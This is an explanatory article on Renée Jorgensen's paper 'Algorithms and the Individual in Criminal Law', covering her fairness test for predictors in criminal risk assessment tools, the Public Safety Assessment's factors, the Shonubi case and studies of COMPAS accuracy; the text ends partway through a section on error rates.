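# Renée Jorgensen's "Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law"

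## What it means to treat a defendant as an individual

*Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* (2021) is a paper by Renée Jorgensen, a philosopher who teaches at the University of Michigan, on whether courts and police may rely on statistical predictions about a person and still treat that person as an individual. She answers that they may in principle, but only under three conditions that she suspects few uses in criminal law can meet. The *Canadian Journal of Philosophy* published the paper online on 11 October 2021 and in print in 2022 (volume 52, issue 1, pages 61 to 77), in a special issue on the political philosophy of data and artificial intelligence. According to her website, Jorgensen published as Renée Jorgensen Bolinger until August 2021. Her *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) spells her surname Jørgensen.

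Jorgensen evaluates the practice of risk assessment. A risk assessment tool is a procedure that uses facts about a person, called predictors, to estimate how likely some outcome is, such as rearrest or a missed court date. Police can use these estimates to decide whom to watch or search, judges to set bail or choose a sentence, and parole boards to decide whom to release.

### How a risk assessment tool works

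The first tool that a parole board adopted came from the sociologist Ernest Burgess and his students at the University of Chicago, and Illinois began using it in its prisons in 1933. Burgess (1936), in *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction*, described the method in four steps. The researchers chose some factors, such as previous criminal record, work record, marital status and conduct in prison. They went through a large number of old cases to see which factors went together with violations of parole. They then summed the favourable and unfavourable factors for each man. Finally they sorted the past cases into groups by their totals and wrote down what share of each group had violated parole. The table for the prison at Joliet drew on 1,000 cases and had nine groups, with violation rates running from 1.5 to 76 per cent. (Jorgensen describes the outcome as rearrest. Burgess's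 tables recorded violation of parole, which also covers breaches of the conditions of release, but nothing in her argument turns on the difference.)

When a prisoner came up for parole, the board received the parole violation rate for his group. Burgess made clear that if inmate A belonged to the group with a 1.5 per cent rate, the board still had to judge for itself whether A would be among the few who violated parole or the many who did not.

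In *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, Stevenson and Cox (2026) report that Burgess's tool gave equal weight to each of its twenty-one factors, and they find the same basic framework in today's more sophisticated tools. One of these is the Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use before trial. According to *How the PSA Works*, a guide from the pretrial reform project APPR, the tool estimates three outcomes from nine factors: failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence. Each factor earns points, weighted by how strongly it was associated with the outcome in past cases. According to APPR's *Pretrial Readiness*, the points for the first two outcomes become scores from 1 to 6, while for violence the tool produces only a warning flag. The weights came from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according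 to the UNM Institute for Social Research's *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*.

Some newer tools use machine learning, in which a program searches a large database for patterns that nobody specified beforehand. These tools can pick up correlations that people had missed, and also correlations that are accidents of the particular database. For Jorgensen's main question the difference between old and new tools matters less than what they share, which is a form of reasoning called actuarial inference. An invented case shows how it goes. Suppose that of 1,000 past defendants with a certain record, 300 missed a court date, and that a new defendant, Dana, has the same record. Then:

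1. Dana has feature G (the record).
2. Among other people with G, 30 per cent had outcome F (a missed court date).
3. So one should be about 30 per cent confident that Dana will have F.

Dana's own life matters only at the first step, where her record puts her in the group. The number is 30 rather than 3 entirely because of what other people did. If a court detains everyone with this record, and new defendants behave like the old ones, about 700 of every 1,000 people detained will be false positives, meaning people the tool flagged as high risk who would have come to court anyway.

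### Why bias and error are not the issue

Public criticism of these tools has mostly concerned their mistakes. The best-known target is COMPAS, a commercial tool that wrongly classed Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Critics also object to spurious correlations and to the weight the tools give to fixed facts from a person's past. Jorgensen takes these problems seriously but sets them aside, because they are mostly problems with using algorithms badly. A developer could in principle find better data and remove the bias, but the score would still measure how often an outcome occurred among people who resemble the defendant. If it is wrong to burden Dana on that basis, even the best possible tool would not avoid the problem.

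She finds this further worry in a 2014 speech by Eric Holder, then US Attorney General, who feared that the tools might undermine "individualized and equal justice". Several philosophers, lawyers and judges had already raised it about statistical evidence in trials. They complained that such evidence in effect makes it a crime to belong to a reference class, the group from which the statistician takes the rate. They thought such evidence violated the right to be treated as an individual. Roughly, this right means that the law must not burden a person merely because of what similar people do, but its exact content is disputed. Until that is settled, nobody can tell whether the right rules out risk assessment tools altogether.

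### What the court objected to in Shonubi

Jorgensen's main legal example is the case of Charles Shonubi, whom customs officers stopped at John F. Kennedy Airport in December 1991. He had swallowed 103 balloons containing 427.4 grams of heroin, and a jury convicted him of importing and possessing it. The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, found that Shonubi had made seven earlier smuggling trips. Weinstein therefore multiplied 427.4 grams by eight and sentenced him for 3,419.2 grams. This raised the range under the federal sentencing guidelines from 78–97 months in prison to 151–188 months, and Weinstein imposed 151.

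The appeal court sent the case back, asking for "specific evidence" of the earlier quantities, such as drug records, admissions or testimony. Weinstein then obtained the quantities seized from 117 other Nigerian heroin swallowers at the same airport over the same period. A government expert had a computer pick seven of these couriers at random, add up their loads, and repeat the process 100,000 times. The expert concluded that there was a 75 per cent probability that Shonubi had carried more than 2,712.6 grams on his seven earlier trips. Weinstein settled on a total of between 1,000 and 3,000 grams and, after an increase for obstruction of justice, again imposed a sentence of 151 months.

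The appeal court rejected this too. Newman (1997) wrote in *United States v. Shonubi* that the court had required specific evidence of what Shonubi had done, but the records showed what 117 other people had done. Weinstein could reply that even the 427.4 grams was an estimate, because a chemist had weighed the heroin in only four of the balloons and multiplied up to 103. Newman answered, among other things, that those four balloons were at least Shonubi's own. So the court objected to extrapolating from other people, not to extrapolation in general.

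The ruling is narrower than it may look. Newman said he was so strict about evidence because the guidelines punished a defendant for related conduct as severely as if a jury had convicted him of it. Jorgensen obscures this point by writing that Shonubi's conviction covered all eight trips, when prosecutors had charged only the last. Newman also left open the possibility that statistics might help once some specific evidence had been presented. The case differs from the use of a risk score, because Shonubi's earlier trips could have left records, while nobody can produce records of an offence that has not yet happened. If the law required specific evidence of future conduct, it would have to give up prediction entirely, by judges as well as by tools. Jorgensen, however, uses the case to ask what moral interest the judges were trying to protect, and does not rest her argument on the legal doctrine.

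### Four readings of the right

Risk tools are rather good at personalising decisions, which is a problem for reading the judges as asking for personalised decisions in place of one-size-fits-all justice. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt points out that actuarial data let a court replace broad sentencing categories with finely tailored ones. (Harcourt is no advocate of the tools. According to Open Road Media's description of his book *Against Prediction*, he concludes that there should be a presumption against prediction.) The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen adds that personalised treatment can leave a person worse off, and that it sits uneasily with the principle that the law should apply generally and equally to everyone. Jorgensen accepts both points, and thinks the personalisation reading also misses what bothered Newman. If the tool takes account of Dana's job, age and address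 as well as her record, it still compares her with a group of other people, only a smaller one. Jorgensen keeps the idea that legal treatment should respond to what the person has done.

Moral philosophers have usually explained this idea in terms of respect. Ronald Dworkin held that detaining someone on a prediction, however accurate, denies their claim to equal respect. Antony Duff argued that the state must presume each citizen harmless until their own criminal conduct shows otherwise, and Alec Walen defends a similar presumption that citizens are law-abiding. Jorgensen is not sure that merely predicting a crime insults anybody. She is more confident about what follows when officials act on the prediction, drawing on her earlier work on statistical evidence.

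Jorgensen claims that intentionally harming someone is reckless or negligent unless one's confidence that the harm is appropriate is both high and resilient. Confidence is resilient when little or no further information, consistent with what one already knows, would push it below the level needed to justify acting. More serious harms require more resilience. Suppose that a judge will detain anyone whose risk is at least 25 per cent. Dana's risk is 30 per cent, so she qualifies. Then the judge learns that she has a steady job, and that of the 200 people in the database with her record and a steady job, only 30 missed a court date. Her risk is now 15 per cent, too low to justify detaining her, although nothing about Dana has changed. Jorgensen concludes that statistical evidence alone is never resilient enough to justify harming a person.

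In the 2021 paper, Jorgensen asserts this more than she argues for it, and there is an obvious reply. New information can also overturn eyewitness testimony, for instance if the street turns out to have been dark. For the argument she refers readers to two earlier papers, whose abstracts are on her page *Research & Works in Progress*. In one of them, she considers why it seems acceptable to conclude that Alex is guilty on the word of a witness who is 80 per cent likely to be accurate, but not because 80 per cent of some group to which Alex belongs are guilty. She suggests that the difference may lie in the moral stakes of a mistake rather than the strength of the evidence. Evidence that traces back to Alex's own voluntary behaviour lowers those stakes, while relying on group statistics plausibly raises them because it exposes every member of the group to a new risk. If higher stakes call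 for more support, 80 per cent can be enough for the witness's testimony but too little for the group statistic. This argument holds up better against the reply because it does not require statistics to be more fragile than testimony.

The law-abiding presumption accounts for much of the right to be treated as an individual. Police treat someone differently when they see that person as a probable offender rather than as someone to protect, and Jorgensen holds that group crime rates do not entitle them to change their view in this way. But a guilty person has defeated the presumption by their own conduct, so on this reading the right does not rule out risk scores in sentencing, where courts use them widely. Jorgensen admits that one could accept this result. She does not, because it seems to her that civic respect requires more than the presumption. A follower of Duff might disagree, and much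 of the case for looking beyond the presumption depends on this judgement.

On a third reading, people have a claim not to bear extra burdens only because of their social identity. Jorgensen distinguishes two versions of this claim and finds both plausible. The legal scholar Jane Bambauer is concerned with groups that carry more than their share of the burdens of law enforcement. Barbara Underwood's version, from a 1979 article, is closer to asking whether a defendant would still face the burden if only her identity, such as her race, were different. Underwood appeals to autonomy, which she thought was most threatened by predictions based on factors beyond a person's control. Jorgensen adopts this emphasis on control and extends it beyond the legally protected categories to other unchosen facts, such as socioeconomic status, and to important personal choices, such as marriage.

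On the last, procedural reading, the right is a claim to an explanation when the state uses its coercive powers. Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need such explanations to hold institutions to account and to reshape the rules they live under. An explanation must therefore be true, understandable and usable, and it must bear some relation to how the officials actually decided. Jorgensen connects this with Justice John Paul Stevens's remark, dissenting in *Samson v. California* (2006), that the requirement of individualised suspicion is a shield against arbitrary action.

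Jorgensen objects that each of these last two readings mistakes one valuable part of treating someone as an individual for the whole, though she offers no counterexample to either. An explanation could fall short by itself. A state could announce in plain language that it detains people from certain neighbourhoods because their neighbours often miss court, and the people it detained would fully understand the policy and still have a grievance.

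### A fair share of the law's burdens

Jorgensen's own proposal is that the right does not protect any single interest. She restates it as "a claim to fair distribution of the benefits and burdens of public law". The benefits include the goods that the other readings picked out, such as respect for autonomy and protection against arbitrary power. The burdens are the costs of enforcement, from police attention to prison. Her reasoning comes to something like this:

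1. Public law is valuable because people can learn from it what to expect, and can hold one another to standards that each had a fair opportunity to meet.
2. It has this value only if officials apply it in ways that people can foresee and act on. This requirement comes before administrative efficiency.
3. Enforcement can cost a particular person their property, liberty or civic rights.
4. Benefits to other people do not make up for that person's loss, and wrongdoing by other people does not weaken that person's claim against it.
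5. So an extra burden on someone must follow from their own responsible action, or bring equally weighty benefits to that same person.
6. So the procedures of criminal law must be justifiable to each person subject to them, and not only on average.

The first two premises come from Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher who gave eight requirements for the rule of law. Laws must be general, public, prospective, clear, free of contradiction, possible to obey and stable, and officials must enforce what the laws require. Jorgensen relies mostly on three of these, because people cannot avoid breaking a law that is secret, unclear or retroactive. But Fuller was writing about rules of conduct, and a predictor such as having an unstable job is not a rule of conduct, since no statute forbids it. His requirements extend to predictors only if, once the state attaches detention or a longer sentence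 to a feature, people need the same fair warning about that feature as they do about a crime. Jorgensen holds this, but someone who thinks Fuller's requirements apply only to the definition of offences will not accept her argument past the second premise.

The fourth premise applies the separateness of persons, familiar from John Rawls's criticism of utilitarianism. It can make sense for a person to accept pain now for a larger gain later, but when the gain goes to someone else, it does not compensate the person in pain. Jorgensen adds a parallel claim about blame. Detaining all 1,000 defendants with Dana's record would prevent 300 missed court dates, and a planner might judge that sufficient reason to do so. But the only justification available to each of the 700 who would have come to court is that other people with similar records failed to appear. Jorgensen holds that this does not justify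 the detention to them, even if the total gain is large. She does not object to anyone knowing the 30 per cent figure, or to the use of probabilities in general.

Unlike the law-abiding presumption, this reading also covers convicted people, who have lost that presumption but still have a claim to a proportionate sentence. Before conviction, fairness requires that everyone have a fair opportunity to avoid hostile encounters with the police and courts. At trial, it requires that nobody face a disproportionate chance of false conviction, and after conviction, that nobody receive disproportionate punishment. Jorgensen uses "fair opportunity" mainly to mean a good enough chance of avoiding these encounters, though she grants that it also matters whether some people's chances are much worse than others'.

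Jorgensen's proposed claim to fair distribution can cover respect, control and explanation because it largely leaves open how much each of them counts. One later objection is that it leaves out the autonomy it was meant to protect. The claim also applies well beyond algorithms, since a judge who sets bail without a tool can distribute burdens unfairly. To apply it to a tool, Jorgensen turns it into requirements on each predictor, concerning whether people can control it, whether they can know about it, and who gains from the burdens they cannot avoid.

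## How to test whether a predictor may be used

The test looks at one predictor at a time. Jorgensen holds that if officials use a factor f as a predictor in administering the criminal law, f must meet at least three conditions:

- Control: f must be "subject to agents' deliberate control".
- Transparency: people must be able to see that officials use f as a predictor, and the basis for decisions must be clear enough for them to criticise or reform it.
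- Burdens: using f may impose extra burdens that people cannot avoid, such as more hassle, a higher risk of false conviction or a harsher punishment. The benefits to the individuals who bear these burdens must outweigh them.

Because Jorgensen writes "at least", a predictor must meet all three conditions, but meeting them may not be enough. She adds a further limit from Underwood, that the state should also leave alone behaviour that people generally regard as private, even if they can control it. If a parole board announced that it counts marital status, one of Burgess's factors, it would still be penalising people for staying single.

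All three conditions follow from the claim to a fair distribution of the law's burdens. If an extra burden must result from a person's own responsible action, the facts that trigger it must be ones the person can do something about. People can deliberately avoid a predictor only if they know which predictors a tool uses and roughly how it uses them, and they need the same knowledge to hold officials to account. Even a public and controllable predictor will catch some people who could not reasonably have avoided it. The burdens condition requires that these people share in the gains, since gains to others do not compensate them. (Jorgensen's introduction is slightly more permissive and allows unavoidable burdens that are either fairly distributed or outweighed by gains to the people who bear them.) Because all three conditions must be met, a benefit cannot justify using a predictor that nobody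 controls.

### What people can really avoid

Jorgensen does not think people have control over living in a high-crime neighbourhood just because they could in principle move. In her view, an extra burden tracks people's choices only if those who have the feature, or at least the law-abiding ones, had a real chance of escaping it. A family that could not afford rent elsewhere had no such chance. For the same reason she rejects a poor education and an unstable family environment as predictors, although she expects both to correlate with offending. She does not say how difficult avoidance may be before the chance stops being real, and critics have pressed her on what counts as control.

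Jorgensen rules out age, gender and race as predictors because nobody can avoid them. She also rules out neighbourhood, income, education, previous police contact, and how many of a person's acquaintances have had police contact or have an arrest record, because these are marks of disadvantage. A state that relies on them exposes people whom society has already treated unfairly to a higher risk of unjustified coercion.

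This reason differs slightly from lack of control. A person can drop a friend with an arrest record more easily than they can raise their income, yet both factors are on the list. So a predictor that people have some control over can still fail the test because of who tends to have it.

### The Public Safety Assessment, factor by factor

The Public Safety Assessment is a good tool for trying this test because its factors and points are public. Jorgensen mentions the tool only in passing, so the verdicts below are an interpretation of her conditions, not her own findings. The points come from *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (APPR). *Validating the Public Safety Assessment in Multnomah County* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026) lists the same factors and weights for that Oregon county, so they are still current.

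| Factor | Points for missing court | Points for a new arrest | Points towards the violence flag | Do people control it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at current arrest | none | 2 if 22 or younger | 1 if 20 or younger and the current charge is violent | No |
| Current violent charge | none | none | 2 | Doubtful |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 | Doubtful |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | 1 for a conviction of either kind | 1 | 1 for a conviction of either kind | Unsettled |
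| Prior felony conviction | (same point as above) | 1 | (same point as above) | Unsettled |
| Prior violent convictions | none | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | Unsettled |
| Missed hearings in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for more | 1 for one, 2 for more | none | Mostly |
| Missed hearing before that | 1 | none | none | Mostly, at the time |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | none | 2 | none | Unsettled |
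| Highest possible total | 7 | 13 | 7 | |

The Public Safety Assessment already omits much of what Jorgensen excludes. It does not rely on race, ethnicity or geography, according to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), and it leaves out housing, employment, health and substance abuse, according to a Stanford Law School fact sheet (2019).

Age clearly fails. Suppose two defendants each have one pending charge and nothing else on their records. The 23-year-old gets three points on the scale for predicting a new arrest, which convert to a score of 3 out of 6. The 22-year-old gets five points and a score of 4, and could have done nothing to avoid the extra points except wait to turn 23.

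The rules for scoring age can also produce odd results. Suppose a man of 22 with one non-violent felony conviction, for which he received probation, has three points and a score of 3 for risk of a new arrest. He misses a hearing and turns 23, and the police then arrest him on the resulting warrant. Under Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), staff use his age at the latest arrest. He loses two points for age and gains one for the missed hearing, so his new-arrest score falls to 2. His missed-court score rises from 2 to 4. The tool could still be used if age were removed, since its missed-court score does not use age.

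Charges are harder to judge because a pending charge is only an allegation, and a law-abiding person cannot be sure of never facing one. A pending charge also seems to count as previous police contact, which Jorgensen explicitly excludes. Yet it can add more points to the score predicting a new arrest than any other factor. It stops counting when the case ends, so an innocent person whose case has been dismissed scores lower than an equally innocent person who is still waiting. The current charge raises the same doubt. Staff start from the charge at booking and rescore if prosecutors later change it from violent to non-violent, so part of the result depends on how an officer described the incident. A defender of the tool could point out that police need some evidence about the individual before they make an arrest, but the evidence they need is much less than proof.

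Missed hearings meet the test best, because most defendants can attend court and know that the court expects them to. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research tells staff not to count a hearing that someone missed because they were in jail, which fits the control condition well. Staff do count missed hearings in cases that the court later dismissed, which seems fair because innocent defendants also have to attend. After two years, a single missed hearing adds one point instead of two to the score for missing court again, and none to the score for a new arrest. But by Jorgensen's standard it matters whether the person had a real chance to attend, and someone who has no transport or can't get time off work may have had less of a chance.

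### Criminal records

The paper does not settle whether a tool may use past convictions. Jorgensen does not list them among the excluded factors, and there is a natural argument for allowing them. A conviction normally follows from something the person did that the law already prohibited, and almost everyone knows that courts treat repeat offenders more harshly. If control means having had a fair chance to avoid acquiring the feature, most convictions were within the person's control.

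If control means being able to change a feature now, prior convictions fail the test, because a person who was convicted at 19 will still have been convicted at 40. Some of Jorgensen's wording supports this reading. Early in the paper she gives a prior conviction as an example of a static factor, and near the end she describes the predictors that pass her test as a subset of the dynamic ones. Taken literally, that excludes convictions. But she also says that her test rules out "a great many static factors", not all of them, and she usually says that people must be able to act to avoid a predictor. Although it doesn't fit everything she wrote, the reading that counts past control probably fits her argument better, because the fair-distribution claim ties burdens to responsible action and past action can be responsible.

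Even on that reading, a criminal record reflects more than conduct. Two people can commit the same offence on streets that the police patrol very differently, and only one of them ends up with a record. The scoring rules also matter. Under the Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research manual, staff count convictions by charge and not by case, so a single fight that leads to three violent convictions earns as many points as three separate fights. A felony conviction still counts as a felony even if the state has since reduced the offence to a misdemeanour. Staff ignore expunged convictions, but getting one expunged requires going through a court. A person has even less control over a past sentence to incarceration, because it depends on the judge's choice. Someone who got probation for a felony has one point towards the new-arrest score, while someone who went to prison for the same felony has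 three.

How much of the tool may still be used therefore depends on the outcome being predicted. Missed hearings can account for five of the seven points for missing court, but only two of the thirteen for a new arrest and none of the seven towards the violence flag. Convictions and incarceration can account for six of the thirteen points for a new arrest. If they fail the test along with age and charges, little of that score remains usable.

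### Is the tool transparent?

The tool does much better on transparency. Anyone can look up the factors and work out a score by hand, although courts have to use software for the official one. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (2022) requires each pretrial report to include the person's result on all nine factors and the three scores. Its *About the Public Safety Assessment* adds that courts should give the scores to the person charged as well as to the lawyers and the judge. By contrast, researchers quoted by NAPSA, the American association of pretrial agencies, complain that the company behind COMPAS refuses to share its factors and weights. NAPSA recommends transparent tools.

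Publication also lets people challenge a tool politically, as the transparency condition requires. According to BillTrack50 (2026), a website that tracks legislation, a New Jersey bill from January 2026 would make the state's pretrial tool count any charge, conviction or civil penalty involving a firearm. Such a reform need not bring the tool closer to meeting the other conditions, and this one would add more allegations to the score.

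Knowing how the Public Safety Assessment assigns points still leaves some gaps. Each jurisdiction writes its own policy for turning scores into conditions of release, so a defendant also has to find the local rules. Lovins and Magnuson report that Multnomah County calculates the violence flag but does not show it to judges, because places that use the tool have found the flag unreliable. A score of 4 also doesn't show how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing. In *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System*, Moore, Gill and colleagues (2025) want tools to give judges specific probabilities, since people tend to overestimate the danger behind a label such as "high risk". Jorgensen's less demanding condition is that people know which predictors count and roughly how, and the Public Safety Assessment meets it.

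### Would publication help people cheat?

An obvious objection is that people who know the predictors will change them and carry on offending. Jorgensen replies that such gaming is a problem only when four things are true at once:

1. The predictor has only a weak or accidental connection with what the tool is trying to detect.
2. People can change the predictor.
3. Changing it costs them little.
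4. They can change it without changing how they really stand on the thing the tool is trying to detect.

She takes the list from *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), an article by the legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg. They argue that blanket claims that disclosure leads to gaming are overblown.

Her first example is the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Applicants know that the test counts, and many take courses to improve their scores. Practising critical reasoning also makes them better at what law school requires, so the fourth item is false and the schools lose nothing by being open about using the test. (She grants that applicants who cannot afford the courses have a different complaint.) The same reasoning applies to missed hearings in the Public Safety Assessment, because defendants can game that factor only by attending their hearings.

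In her other example, the police announce that they treat large purchases of ammonium nitrate fertiliser, which bombers have used, as a warning sign. Would-be bombers then have a reason to avoid it, which makes their plan harder to carry out. There should also be fewer false positives, because a farmer who needs fertiliser can switch to another kind or object to the policy. The example is less convincing if the police publish the exact quantity that attracts attention, because a bomber could stay below it. Perhaps the condition allows the police to withhold that figure, since people need to know only roughly how officials use a predictor.

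Jorgensen recognises that the control condition makes gaming easier. People can change any predictor that passes it, and she thinks they can usually do so without much burden, so the second and third items will normally be true. If the first and fourth are also true, secrecy would help the police, and her argument against it is then a moral one. The state would be exposing people to searches, and at worst to wrongful punishment or violence by its officers, because of a feature that has little to do with crime. She holds that neither the prevention of harm, nor necessity, nor democratic approval can justify doing this secretly. If the burdens fall mostly on a group that is already disadvantaged, its members can also object that the choice of predictor does not treat them as political equals. She allows for a few exceptions. Her argument also assumes that the police have other adequate means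 of enforcing the law, so it is weaker for offences that are very hard to detect in any other way.

Other work supports Jorgensen on the practical side. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) mathematically models firms whose users try to game their algorithms, and identifies a broad set of conditions under which the firm gains from disclosure. This result counts against the assumption that openness always harms the decision-maker, although police departments are not firms. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) add that appeals to gaming and trade secrecy can mask self-serving behaviour by decision-makers.

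### Opaque models and retroactive predictors

Another objection is that transparency is impossible because nobody can explain how a complex machine-learning model reaches its results. Jorgensen answers that this is true of only some models, mainly those produced by unconstrained deep learning on very large numbers of variables. She also thinks criminal courts do not need such models, because when she wrote in 2021, complex models had not reliably beaten simple rules at predicting social outcomes such as arrests. A sufficiently accurate new model could overturn this empirical claim. But if a simple model is about as accurate, it is the better choice, since opacity can hide mistakes. Moore and colleagues, most of whom are computer scientists, reject opaque tools in criminal justice for a reason that does not depend on accuracy. They compare an opaque system to a witness whom the defendant cannot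 cross-examine. They accept that source code may stay unpublished, as long as the people affected can understand the logic.

Jorgensen also objects to using the unexpected correlations that machine learning can find, and her objection would hold even if the models improved. Suppose a model shows that people who changed their phone number twice in a year miss court more often, and Dana did this last year. The changes had no legal significance when she made them, but now they count towards detaining her. Using the model this way attaches a consequence to an innocent act after the fact, much as a retroactive law would. Fuller's requirement that laws be prospective was meant to prevent this.

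How widely this argument applies depends on what officials do with the discovery. If they published the new predictor, waited, and counted only number changes from then on, people would have fair warning. The argument is strongest against models whose new predictors are applied to past conduct straight away, or that keep changing. It also has less to do with machine learning than it first seems. The developers of the Public Safety Assessment derived its weights from past cases too, but people already expect courts to care about missed hearings.

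### Why deleting race does not remove it

Developers often try to make a tool fair by removing race from the data. Johnson explains in *Algorithmic Bias* why this tends to fail. The program is built to find whatever best predicts the outcome. If race correlates with the outcome in the data, and postcode correlates with race, a program that cannot use race will do nearly as well by using postcode, even if nobody intends this. Johnson gives the example of an imaginary program that predicts who is bad with computers. Its data don't include age, but they do include how much each person trusts Fox News, whose viewers are mostly older, so the program still classes older people as bad with computers.

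Removing the proxies as well may make a program less accurate, because past discrimination has shaped so much of society that the best available predictors are often proxies for a disadvantaged group. Johnson concludes that the problem has no purely algorithmic solution. One remedy she favours but does not develop is to let a program refer openly to race to counterbalance the effect of the proxies. The control condition seems to conflict with this remedy, because a correction for race still makes a person's score depend on their race. Jorgensen cites Johnson's argument but does not discuss the remedy.

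Police records are often inaccurate, which adds to the trouble that proxies cause even when every record is accurate. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) uses "dirty data" to mean records produced or influenced by corrupt, biased or unlawful policing, including arrests of people on whom officers had planted evidence. The paper examines thirteen American jurisdictions that developed or used predictive policing while their police were subject to official investigations or court settlements over misconduct. In nine of them, data from the period of misconduct was available to the predictive systems. The study shows a risk, not a measured effect, because secrecy often kept the researchers from finding out which data a system had used.

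The evidence is strongest for Chicago, where the police ranked people by their risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The Strategic Subject List contained 398,684 people when the data became public in 2017, after a freedom of information lawsuit. It included 56 per cent of the city's Black men under 30, a group that police had disproportionately subjected to unlawful stops. Most of the factors came from arrests rather than convictions. One was the number of times a person had been shot, over which people have almost no deliberate control. Another was a "trend" in criminal activity that the police never publicly defined. Even with perfect data, the list would have failed both the control and the transparency conditions.

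Jorgensen doubts that larger databases would solve this. More data can expose chance correlations, but the overlap between race and conditions such as poor schools and low incomes is not due to chance, so more data will only confirm it. The predicted outcome can be tainted as well as the predictors. A tool that predicts new arrests partly predicts where the police will look and whom they will stop, even if every predictor passes her test.

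## What the test implies for bail, sentencing, parole and financial crime

Applying the burdens condition requires knowing how often the tools are right, because detaining people on poor predictions prevents little crime and so benefits hardly anyone. Jorgensen draws most of her evidence from COMPAS. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, staff ask a defendant 137 questions after arrest, including whether a parent has ever been in jail and how many friends take illegal drugs. The software turns the answers into scores from 1 to 10 and labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

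### How accurate the tools are

The company that owns COMPAS put its overall accuracy at about 68 per cent, meaning that about two-thirds of people either had a low score and avoided rearrest for two years or had a medium or high score and were rearrested in that time. Jorgensen also cites an audit of the tool in Broward County, Florida, in which 61 per cent of the people COMPAS had rated high risk were rearrested. For violent crime the figure was only 20 per cent. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the audit's method.

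That 20 per cent is better than it sounds, because violent rearrest was rare. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, report that only 11 per cent of defendants in the Broward data had a violent rearrest, so the people COMPAS flagged were nearly twice as likely as average to have one. High accuracy can also mislead. COMPAS was right about violent rearrest 89 per cent of the time in the same data, but predicting that nobody would be rearrested for violence would have been just as accurate. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* puts the error rate of that prediction at between 5 and 20 per cent, depending on the group.

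Jorgensen's evidence includes a 2018 experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College. They randomly selected 1,000 people from a set of 7,214 Broward County defendants and recruited 400 participants online. Each participant read 50 short descriptions listing a defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal record, and predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. Twenty participants judged each case, and the majority's answer counted as the group's prediction. A second round of participants also learned the defendant's race. *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* (Bansak, 2018) reports that the majority was right 67.0 per cent of the time without race and 66.5 per cent with it. COMPAS scored 65.2 per cent, which *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (Dartmouth, 2018) treats as statistically the same.

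Dressel and Farid also tried simple formulas. One used seven facts about each defendant and was 66.6 per cent accurate, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* Another used only age and number of previous convictions and was 67 per cent accurate, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018).

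Jorgensen writes that the two-factor formula outperformed all the other methods. That is too strong, because the gaps are two percentage points at most, and the formula did no better than the participants' majority vote. A safer claim is that two facts did as well as anything else. She also doesn't mention that the participants did well only as a group. The average participant was right 62 per cent of the time, and the worst only 38 per cent. In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues point out that COMPAS did significantly better, statistically, than individual participants. They also object that participants found out after every answer whether they had been right, which judges rarely do.

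Lin and colleagues tested this objection. Under the original conditions they got nearly the same result: participants were right 64 per cent of the time and COMPAS 65 per cent. But algorithms were more accurate than participants in three other datasets. On violent rearrest in Broward County, COMPAS was right 89 per cent of the time, while participants were right 83 per cent of the time with feedback and 60 per cent without it. They kept overestimating the risk, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare violent rearrest was.

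The same study is relevant to Jorgensen's claim that tools using only static factors outperform those that add dynamic ones. When the researchers added ten more facts to their own formula, including some about work, education and drug use, it ranked people by risk more accurately. Holsinger and colleagues add that few of the dynamic factors COMPAS collects affect its overall risk score, so its results are little help in judging whether such factors improve accuracy. Better accuracy from these factors would do little to make the tools acceptable by Jorgensen's standards, since she regards employment and education as marks of disadvantage. Of the two facts in the simple formula, age fails her control condition and past convictions may fail it too.

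More recent work supports her preference for simple models. *Interpretable, Fair & Accurate Machine Learning for Crim. Recid. Prediction* (2020) found that models people can read, some short enough to write as a table, matched opaque ones and beat both COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) cites similar evidence and warns that a model trained in one jurisdiction often works poorly in another. Advanced machine learning still seems rare in the tools courts use, according to *Man and machine* (2026).

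Her view that accuracy has reached a plateau is now more doubtful. In 2025, *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* reported results for a new model on British conviction records. The measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. Guessing gives 0.5, earlier models averaged 0.75, and the new model scored 0.046 above the previous best. The gain is noticeable, but predictions about any one person are still far from certain.

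### What the people wrongly flagged gain

Among defendants who would not be rearrested, COMPAS would rate about 404 of every 1,000 Black defendants and 254 of every 1,000 white defendants as medium or high risk, at the error rates Jorgensen reports. ProPublica cites a 2006 study that found a similar gap in another tool, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised. Among 532 men on work release, the tool wrongly classed 42.7 per cent of African Americans as high risk, compared with 27.7 per cent of white men.

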